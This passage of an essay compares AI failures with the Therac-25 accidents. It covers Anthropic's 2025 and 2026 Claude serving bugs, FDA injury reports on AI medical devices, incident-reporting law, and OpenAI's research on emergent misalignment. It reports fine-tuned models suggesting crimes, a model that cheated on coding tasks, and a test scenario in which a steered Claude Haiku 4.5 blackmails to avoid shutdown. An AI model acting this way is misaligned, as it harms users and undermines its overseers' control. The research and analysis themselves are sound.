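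The GPT-6.1 Astra decision also differs from the one that OpenAI got wrong in 2025, because GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on tests that OpenAI already had, while GPT-4o did well on its tests and failed in a way that none of them measured. Cancelling a model with poor scores shows that a company takes its tests seriously, but AECL, and OpenAI in April 2025, trusted favourable evidence too much. OpenAI's promise to block a launch when test results are good but testers are uneasy is therefore the relevant one. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI keeps that promise, because a company that delays a model on a tester's hunch has no failed test to announce.

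## Ordinary software faults in Anthropic's service in 2025

OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's flattery by restoring an older set of weights. Later in 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic traced the problem to faults in the ordinary code that runs the model.

To answer questions, a model needs serving code as well as weights. This is conventional software that sends each request to a suitable server, divides the calculation among chips and turns the resulting probabilities into text. Engineers decide what this code does, as AECL's programmer did for the Therac-25, and a fault in it can spoil an answer even if the weights haven't changed since training. In *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers*, Bjarke Roune, who led the software work on one generation of Google's AI chips, calls an error an AI software bug if the model would have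 got the answer right had the software done the calculations properly, and an AI mistake if the model can't find the right answer even though everything works as intended.

### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, published on 17 September 2025, covers three faults in the serving code. The names in the table refer to different Claude models.

| Fault | Introduced | Requests affected | Repair |
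|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4: 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) | Fix released 4 September, in place everywhere by 18 September |
| Stray characters | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September; no share published | Change reversed 2 September |
| Compiler error | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, probably some for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share published | Change reversed on Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, on Opus 3 on 12 September |

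The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long requests, of up to a million tokens. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more there. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google were much less affected. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and were under 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

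The routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that began on the wrong server would probably stay there. If each message had been misrouted independently 0.8 per cent of the time, about 15 per cent of 20-message conversations would have included a bad answer, usually only one. If every conversation had stayed on the server where it started, 0.8 per cent of them would have been bad from beginning to end, and the other users would have seen nothing wrong. The real pattern was somewhere in between, so users' reports contradicted each other.

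The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anyone can spot a stray Thai greeting without judging the quality of the answer, and Anthropic has since added an automatic check for unexpected characters before each release.

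### The workaround that hid a fault

The third fault was in the step that picks the next token. Claude's serving code ranks the possible tokens by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 99 or 99.9 per cent, and chooses among those at random. Each model runs across dozens of chips or more, so ranking the tokens means comparing numbers on different chips. To save time, Anthropic used approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but may make errors among the least probable ones, where they should hardly matter.

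In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the code sometimes lost the most probable token when random sampling was off, and they added a workaround. The cause turned out to be rounding. The model calculated its probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. In a simplified example, one step records the highest probability as 0.501, and another step, with fewer digits, records the same token's probability as 0.5. A search for tokens with a probability of at least 0.501 then finds none.

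In August 2025 the engineers rewrote the code to remove this mismatch, and took out the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. It was no longer needed for the rounding problem, but it had also been hiding a deeper bug in approximate top-k. That bug produced completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations, and it began to affect customers once the workaround was gone.

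The compiler bug was very hard to diagnose. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Fritz Hager could produce Malfunction 54 at will once he had learned to type fast enough, but Anthropic never reproduced the compiler error on Sonnet 4, and reversed the change there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact ranking method, which had become fast enough to use, and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

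The Therac-20's fuses also masked a software error, but they were there for protection, and a blown fuse at least showed that something was wrong. Anthropic's workaround protected customers from the deeper bug by accident. Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that nobody inadvertently undoes them later. That is good advice, but it would not have been enough here, because the engineers would have recorded the rounding problem as the reason, and they had fixed that problem.

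A direct test of the ranking step would have had a better chance of catching the fault. Leveson recommends testing a program's modules separately, because testing the whole system is not enough, and repeating the tests after every change. Unlike a chatbot's advice, a top-k search has an exact specification: it must return the *k* largest numbers in a list, which a slower program can find by sorting. An approximate version needs a looser rule, but it can still require the results to always include the most probable token.

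Theorem Labs' *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* describes tests generated from the specification alone, without Anthropic's example of the failure. With random testing, a bug that is 1,000 times rarer takes about 1,000 times as many tests to find. Theorem Labs says the computing its method needs grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so finding such a bug would add only a fixed amount of computing. But its engineers knew which function to test because Anthropic had already identified it publicly. Roune considers the compiler that had this bug the most thoroughly tested of any for machine learning.

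### Complaints that looked like noise

In early August, some users reported worse answers, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish these reports from normal variation in user feedback. By late August, according to The Decoder, developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected that Anthropic was limiting the model's performance or had quietly replaced it. Complaints jumped on 29 August. The company did not immediately connect them with that day's change to how work was distributed, which had looked routine.

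Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice posted on its status page on 9 September, confirmed two faults that the company had already repaired and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped to isolate them. Users had found the Therac-25's problems too, but Leveson and Turner write that those users had to force AECL to respond. Unlike the staff at Yakima, Claude's users could compare their experiences in public without waiting for the company. They correctly noticed that the answers had become worse, but by Anthropic's account they were mistaken about the cause. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, which outsiders can't check from the answers alone.

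Anthropic's tests had not shown the decline. One reason the company gives, which applies particularly to language models, is that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A test that scores only the final result can therefore miss an error along the way. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations in which the faults occurred, unless users had submitted them as feedback. These rules protect users but slow down an investigation. AECL's difficulty was different, because it had no record of what its machine had done.

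The larger difficulty is that a model's answers vary anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 80 per cent of programming problems on the right server and 60 per cent on the wrong one. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, the overall score falls from 80 to 79.84 per cent. In a test of *n* problems, chance alone typically moves the score by about

√(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*) = 0.4/√*n*

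The test would need 250,000 problems for the drop to be twice as large as the typical effect of chance. In the worst hour, with 16 per cent of requests on the wrong servers, the score would fall to 76.8 per cent and 625 problems would be enough. If engineers tested the two kinds of server separately, the gap between their scores would be 20 percentage points, and about 40 problems on each would be enough.

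Leveson's point about modules applies here too. When a small test of each part would expose a fault, a bigger test of the whole service is an inefficient way to find it. The tests also have to run on the servers that customers use, because a request sent directly to a correctly configured server would not expose the routing fault. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live servers. When it published its account, it had already developed tests that better distinguish working code from broken code, and it said it would keep improving them.

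### How much worse it could have been

These faults are not known to have physically injured anyone. Roune says the worst bugs are those that give wrong results only some of the time, and hopes that no one received bad medical advice or bad guidance on suicide because of this one. The lack of reported injuries is only weakly reassuring. The patients at Tyler felt the beam, but a person who followed a bad answer in August 2025 could hardly have known that a compiler had contributed to it.

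Anthropic repaired its faults much faster than AECL did. The longest-lasting fault persisted for about six weeks, from its introduction to the last repair. Anthropic also published an account detailed enough for outside engineers to criticise. Willison welcomed it, as he had welcomed OpenAI's second explanation of the GPT-4o update. AECL refused to show the hospitals its source code. Anthropic's repairs were easier in one respect, because it could change the code on its own servers, while AECL had to modify eleven machines in hospitals.

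The promised improvements did not prevent another episode. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a further decline to three changes in its products. One was a coding error. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The error passed human and automated code reviews, as well as tests of small pieces of code and of the whole program. The company's own testing also missed it because an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The company took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that the slow response to complaints was testing developers' loyalty.

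The other two changes were deliberate. In March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster, knowing from its own tests that the results would be slightly worse, and told users so in the product. It reversed the change on 7 April after users objected. Users who suspected that Anthropic had traded some quality for speed were partly right, though the company's claim that it never intentionally degrades its models may be true of the models themselves.

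The third change, on 16 April, added a system prompt instruction telling Claude to keep its final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing the prompt's lines one at a time, and found that the instruction caused a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation. Anthropic withdrew it after four days. The instruction was clear and did what it was meant to do, so programmers could not have found the problem by reading it. They had to run the model to see how it responded.

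### Checking the code before blaming the model

The usual lessons of software engineering apply unchanged to the code that serves a model. A router or a ranking function has a specification, and engineers can test it in isolation, compare versions and reverse a bad release without understanding the model's weights.

It also lets them test whether the weights caused a bad answer, by running the same weights on the same request with a second, trusted version of the serving code. Comparing the probabilities for each next token is much more sensitive than comparing only the text, which is unreliable because sampling makes answers differ. Two correct versions should give the same probabilities except for small rounding differences, so a large gap suggests a fault in the code. If the probabilities agree and the answer is still bad, the engineers have a reason to look at the weights or at the instructions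 the model received.

This check takes far less work than searching a neural network for the origin of a behaviour, so it makes sense to do it first. Anthropic's faults do not show how often the check would find the cause. It would not have found the cause of GPT-4o's flattery, because the servers running the model apparently worked correctly.

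## Injury reports about medical devices that use AI

Clinics that used the Therac-25 relied on AECL to tell them about injuries to patients at other clinics. Hospitals now depend less on manufacturers for this information. American law requires hospitals to report serious injuries, and the FDA publishes a database of reports called MAUDE. The FDA also lists the medical devices using AI that it has authorised, at least 1,357 by early 2026. These records make it possible to test the Therac-25 lesson about dismissed reports on medical devices that use AI.

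### The TruDi navigation system

Sinus surgeons work close to the brain, the eyes and the carotid arteries. A navigation system shows them where the tip of an instrument is on a scan of the patient's head. Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, had sold one called TruDi for about three years when it announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) carries the findings of a Reuters investigation into what happened next.

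Before the change, the FDA had received seven reports of TruDi malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which by November 2025 included injuries to at least ten people. In most of those cases, TruDi allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull.

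Two women who had strokes after sinus operations in Texas, in June 2022 and May 2023, have sued. Each says that damage to a carotid artery led to her stroke and that TruDi's AI contributed. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations. One suit alleges that he warned the company of unresolved problems before it added the AI. It also alleges that Acclarent rushed the technology to market and aimed for only 80 per cent accuracy in some of it. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order keeps some of the supporting records from the public.

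Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the FDA reports show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong. It also says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI.

Integra's reply is more careful than AECL's, which told Yakima that its machine could not have caused the burns. Integra is right that the FDA's reports contain too little information to show that the AI caused an injury, but they also contain too little to rule it out.

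Acclarent said the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. This description raises a difficulty for the lawsuits, because most of the reported injuries allegedly came from a false reading of where an instrument was rather than from route planning. The AI could still have contributed, since a change to one part of a program can disturb another. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if they could show how the new feature made the system display the instrument in the wrong place.

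### Why the count cannot settle the cause

The number of reports a device attracts depends on three things:

reports = operations × problems per operation × share of problems reported

Reports rose from eight in about three years to a hundred in about four, a roughly ninefold increase in the yearly rate. If surgeons used TruDi three times as often after 2021, and staff became three times as likely to report a problem, reports would rise ninefold even if each operation was as safe as before. The FDA's database lacks the figures needed to check this. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* states that reports alone cannot establish how often an event happens or what caused it, because many events go unreported, nobody has verified the device's role, and nobody knows how often people use the device. The agency also sometimes receives several reports of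 one incident.

People have long complained that sinus navigation systems show wrong positions. *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) counted 1,857 adverse events in reports on these systems from 2018 to 2022. Imprecision accounted for 427 of them, and 14 were leaks of the fluid around the brain. Such leaks were much more likely when the system was imprecise than when it had some other problem.

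TruDi also had faults that may not have involved AI. In November 2021, soon after Acclarent introduced the new features, the company recalled 1,543 suction instruments because it had calibrated them incorrectly. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), a copy of the recall record, lists damage to the carotid artery as a possible consequence. In September 2023, Acclarent told hospitals to stop using certain curettes (scraping instruments) with one version of the software until they had installed an update. The screen showed the tip of the curette in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as "Software Design Change", which could mean a change to the AI or to any other part of the program.

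Both women had a sinus widened with a balloon. Neither recall concerned those balloons, so neither readily explains the strokes. But the recalls make a simple comparison of the years before and after 2021 unreliable, because the AI was not the only thing that changed.

Better evidence would come from the individual operations. Investigators would need to know which software version was running, whether the surgeon was using the AI feature, and what position the screen showed. They could compare that position with scans of the injury, then run the same data through the software with and without the AI. This would resemble the comparison between the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, except that the two versions would differ only in the AI.

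The count is still a good reason to investigate. At Marietta in 1985, one injury and a physicist's question did not establish the cause, but they gave AECL enough reason to look for it.

### Recalls and reports across AI devices

Several studies have looked for patterns across all the AI devices the FDA has authorised. Nearly all of them reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer does not have to test it on patients first.

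In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, and 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general.

That comparison probably makes AI devices look worse than they are. Many were new, and a device the FDA cleared in early 2024 could only have had an early recall by that November. The same study gives a fairer measure by adjusting for time on the market, with 3.4 per cent of the devices recalled within one year and 8.2 per cent within five.

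Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (no published test on patients or their data) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. The researchers suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too soon. Another possibility is that these companies sell more units, which gives users more chances to find a fault.

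The newest study only weakly supports the link between recalls and missing clinical evidence. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024, 43 of which were recalled. Recalls affected 2.6 per cent of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8 per cent of those without one. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that devices with missing information about such studies had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect.

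A stronger result in the same study was that devices combining software with hardware had about 4.5 times the recall rate of software sold alone. A recall of an AI device may therefore have little to do with AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices and found 113 recalls affecting 40 of them. Three-quarters of the recalls involved software problems, such as missing scans and machines that were slow to start. Two devices were recalled because lubricating grease left marks on images of the head.

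Reports of individual events are even harder to interpret. Reuters found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, and only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and judged that AI might have played a part in 108 and that another 148 contained too little information to tell.

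*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) links 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 and explains why so many of the reports are uninformative. None of them gave the location of the event, and 32 per cent lacked its date, compared with 22 per cent for medical devices in general. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their manufacturers may have been the most diligent about reporting, so the counts do not show that these products were the most dangerous.

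The categories are also misleading. The database contained two deaths, both of users of the glucose monitor, but nothing in the reports suggested that the monitor was involved. In another case, a heart scan analysis missed a patient's disease, and the company reported an injury. The company then investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software.

Human error and poor input data appear to be common causes. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarises an earlier study of 266 safety events, which traced 82 per cent to problems with getting data into the AI and 11 per cent to the device, including its algorithms. But these figures include only problems that people noticed, and a nurse can more easily notice that a scan failed to load than that an algorithm is slightly less accurate than it should be.

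### Failures that one report cannot describe

An incident form records what went wrong with a device on a particular occasion. Babic and colleagues give an example of a fault that a report about one patient could not reveal. Suppose a program gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, and she turns out not to have it. That is not necessarily a mistake, because one in five patients with that score should not have the disease. But if the program gives 100 patients that score and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong.

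Poorer accuracy for some patients is similar. Suppose 100 hospitals use a program to find a disease, and each has 100 patients with it, 90 from a majority group and 10 from a minority group. The program misses 5 per cent of cases in the majority group and 15 per cent in the minority group. Overall, it misses 6 per cent, which might be within the maker's stated limits.

The chance that one hospital sees no more than one miss among its ten minority patients is

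0.85¹⁰ + 10 × 0.15 × 0.85⁹ ≈ 0.54

So more than half the hospitals would see one miss or none, which is what they would expect if the program worked equally well for everyone. Across all 100 hospitals, however, the program would miss about 150 of the 1,000 minority patients with the disease, instead of 50. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but finding it requires counting the patients in each group whom the program diagnosed correctly, and nobody files incident reports about correct diagnoses.

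Manufacturers often provide no baseline for such a comparison either. Lin and colleagues found published demographic information about study patients for only 31 of 691 devices, and an assessment of performance in different groups for only 60.

Accuracy can also decline without any change to the device. A program that learned from one hospital's patients may do worse at another, or at the same hospital a few years later, because the patients differ. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use, and check whether similar patients get similar results. This would help with changes that manufacturers know about. Finding the others requires comparing the program's answers with what later happened to the patients, which is slow and expensive.

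### Who must report, and how quickly

When the Therac-25 accidents began, American rules required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA. Leveson and Turner cite a study by Congress's auditors that found the FDA knew of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 extended the reporting requirement to hospitals.

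Legislators have since written reporting rules for AI in general. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The European Union's AI Act has one reporting rule for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and another for the most powerful general-purpose models. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

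| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recurred | FDA | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| US device rules, since the 1990 law | Hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries | Deaths: FDA and manufacturer. Injuries: manufacturer | 10 working days |
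| SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | California's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | "Serious incidents", including deaths and serious harm to health | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
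| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| Paris Call | Signatories, voluntarily | Serious incidents | Shared alerts | None |

Article 73 has little practical effect yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 55 has applied since August 2025.

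American device rules require a hospital or manufacturer to report when it has information that reasonably suggests a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, even without proof. This low threshold is one reason the database contains so many doubtful reports, and also why the rule would have covered the suspicions at Marietta.

Even so, the 1990 law might not have brought that accident to the FDA's attention quickly. The patient survived, and hospitals report non-fatal injuries to the manufacturer and send the FDA only an annual summary. The clinic's physicist had already asked AECL about the machine. Under the law, his question would have become a formal report, and AECL would have found it harder to say later that it had received none. But the FDA would still have relied on AECL to pass the report on.

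SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. Most of its categories concern catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Fewer injuries count only in special circumstances, such as when a developer loses control of its model. The six Therac-25 overdoses, at four hospitals over 19 months, would not have qualified as a catastrophe. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to one person at a time would not qualify either, however often it did so.

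### What carries over from medical devices

The duty to investigate applies to AI with little change. FDA rules require a manufacturer to investigate each reportable event and evaluate its cause. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to investigate without delay, and forbids it to alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes before it has told the authorities. This rule would be useful for any learned system, because a company can replace a model overnight.

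Such duties leave the manufacturer to investigate itself. The FDA has received at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors, which use AI to filter out false alarms, failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to user confusion or to how data appeared on screen, and said that no patient was harmed. Its conclusions may well be right, but the company declined to explain every case fully, so outsiders cannot check them.

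Regulators could check injury reports about AI devices if they had enough staff. The FDA receives over two million reports a year about medical devices of all kinds, according to its *MDR Data Files*. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 people in the agency's main unit for assessing AI devices left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The health department says the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

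The other lesson that transfers easily is to tell users about one another's incidents. The staff at Yakima might have suspected the Therac-25 sooner if they had known about Marietta and Hamilton. A hospital can now search the FDA's database. In the EU, manufacturers must issue notices when they correct a safety problem, and national regulators publish those notices. The newer AI laws require less disclosure. SB 53 keeps individual reports confidential and requires the state to publish only an anonymous annual summary from 2027. Article 73 requires reports to the authorities but creates no general duty to warn other customers. A business whose AI system gave a harmful answer could therefore be as unaware of similar incidents elsewhere as Yakima was, even if the developer had obeyed the law.

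### When a bad answer leaves no burn

The patient at Yakima had striped burns, and the men at Tyler felt the beam. A person who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may notice only that an illness is getting worse, which often happens without bad advice. The doctor may never ask about the chatbot, and the patient may not think to mention it.

Harm can also be too widely scattered for anyone to see a pattern. Suppose an update leads one user in 100,000 to stop taking a medicine they need. Among 500 million users, that would be 5,000 people, most of them with different doctors. Each doctor would have less evidence than Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, who had two patients injured at his hospital within three weeks, with the same error message each time.

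For this kind of harm, a report about an update would be more useful than a report about a patient. A developer could compare samples of conversations about medicines before and after each update, and report any increase in dangerous advice without waiting for someone to trace an injury. Privacy rules would limit what the developer's staff could read, as they did when Anthropic investigated complaints about Claude in 2025. It would be harder still to find a reliable way to recognise bad advice.

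When someone does report a harmful answer, the developer may be unable to reproduce it, because a chatbot's output is usually partly random. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 200 attempts, an engineer who asks the question ten times has a 95 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The engineer would have to ask it about 600 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the dangerous answer. AECL's engineers had similar trouble reproducing the error at Tyler.

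A saved conversation avoids part of this problem because it shows what the model wrote, even if the model never writes it again. The developer can then investigate how often the model gives such answers without relying on the user's memory. This works only if the developer has kept the conversation and recorded which version of the model produced it. A reporting law could require both, at least for conversations that a user or doctor has linked to an injury.

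## Finding and repairing the cause of bad behaviour inside a neural network

A saved conversation shows a developer what a model did, but somebody still has to work out why. Sceptics of the Therac-25 comparison say that nobody can do this for a neural network. Emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects, is a good test of their claim. Researchers have studied this failure closely and can produce it at will, whereas AECL's engineers could not reproduce most of their accidents.

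### From insecure code to bank robbery

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

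Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. The flaws in the code therefore can't be the whole cause.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result and looked for its cause inside the model. They asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

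They also tried bad advice in place of bad code. In eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on the correct answers caused no misalignment. But after fine-tuning on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, so skimming the training data might not catch the problem.

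The effect also appeared when the researchers supplied no bad answers. They used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, and gave higher scores to inaccurate answers. Some of the resulting models referred in their reasoning to a "bad boy" persona. Damage to the models' safety training cannot be the whole cause, because a version of GPT-4o that never had that training also became misaligned.

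The rate varies a lot with the model and the data. In a study by Turner and colleagues that the OpenAI team cites, a model with only 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of its answers were coherent.

### A search through 2.1 million features

As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single one of these numbers rarely has a clear meaning. Wang and colleagues therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the whole list as a sum of a few patterns from a very large stock:

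**x** ≈ a₁**d**₁ + a₂**d**₂ + a₃**d**₃ + …

Here **x** is the list of activations, each **d** is a fixed pattern called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature at that moment. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero. With only a few features active at a time, a researcher can look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what it represents.

The sparse autoencoder for GPT-4o's middle layer had 2.1 million features. To narrow them down, the researchers ran the original model and the misaligned ones on the same 44 questions and ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen. They kept about 1,000. Then they tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's pattern to the activations at every token:

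**x**′ = **x** + s**d**

A positive s raises the feature and a negative s lowers it. If s is too large, the answers turn into nonsense, so the researchers chose values that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment.

They named the strongest feature "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Raising it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and lowering it in the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. In that comparison, the increase in this feature alone perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tuned models from the aligned ones. Most of the other nine features related to sarcasm or fiction.

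Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the villainous patterns because they make such answers more probable, but those patterns also affect answers about money, politics and other subjects. This explanation is plausible and fits the personas that appeared in o3-mini's written reasoning.

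### Was that a diagnosis?

The OpenAI study did well at locating the cause, which is the first part of a diagnosis. When the researchers kept the questions in the training data but replaced correct answers with incorrect ones, the misbehaviour appeared. They also found features inside the network that changed in the same way across misaligned models.

The steering experiments are strong evidence that these features produce the failure, and more direct evidence than investigators had for the 1987 accident at Yakima, where nobody reproduced the overdose. Steering shows that a feature can cause bad behaviour, but not that fine-tuning worked through that feature alone. When the researchers raised the toxic persona feature, the model recommended more illegal acts but made no more factual errors. Other features had different effects, and no single feature's effects matched any misaligned model's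 pattern of misbehaviour. The researchers say that their understanding of the rest of the mechanism is limited.

The steering was necessary because a feature's name can mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seemed to represent green. When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, turning down one feature changed the answer to "Red", but turning down the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to be about the codes programmers use for colours. In ten groups of similar-looking features, Claude Opus 4.7 used the texts that activated each feature to try to pick the one that would change an answer. Its average score was 0.457, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5. Telling it which later features each one influenced and which words each one promoted improved the score to 0.355.

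Anthropic's researchers found several features related to desperation and tested them in a fictional scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally refuses. Raising one feature made it blackmail, but raising the others had no effect. An investigator who stopped after finding an active "desperation" feature could easily have blamed the wrong one.

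The failure was surprisingly easy to remove, by one measure. Wang and colleagues trained the GPT-4o model they had fine-tuned on insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent, which reflected a single ambiguous answer. Similarly brief training on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5 per cent.

However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, even though the health examples had mostly suppressed its wider misbehaviour. In a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their starting level even after five times as much retraining. The repair therefore made the model much safer to talk to but did not completely remove the misbehaviour.

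Emergent misalignment therefore shows that people can diagnose at least some of a neural network's failures. In the Therac-25's program, the instruction that let the Class3 counter roll over to zero was a mistake, and AECL could replace it with a better one. But engineers cannot simply delete a network's toxic persona feature, because a model probably needs something like it to write a villain's dialogue or to recognise abuse. The feature causes trouble when it becomes too active in response to an ordinary question, and no particular weight is responsible for that.

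The training data comes closer to a faulty line of code, because people can read it, but no single example caused the misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers were wrong, but it took 75 per cent with the code examples.

The features also gave a kind of warning that the Therac-25's operators never had. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the score on the 44 questions was still zero. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but scored zero on the same questions.

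Wang and colleagues knew which feature to watch because they had already studied the failure. To see how much this helped, they repeated the first stage of the search without the 44 questions, comparing activations only on the training data. The toxic persona feature and three of the sarcastic ones still ranked in the top 100. An auditor might have noticed them, but would still have had to show that they mattered without knowing what misbehaviour to look for. The researchers call their case relatively straightforward, since the misbehaviour was known and easy to reproduce, and the fine-tuning that caused it was brief.

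### Training on the test

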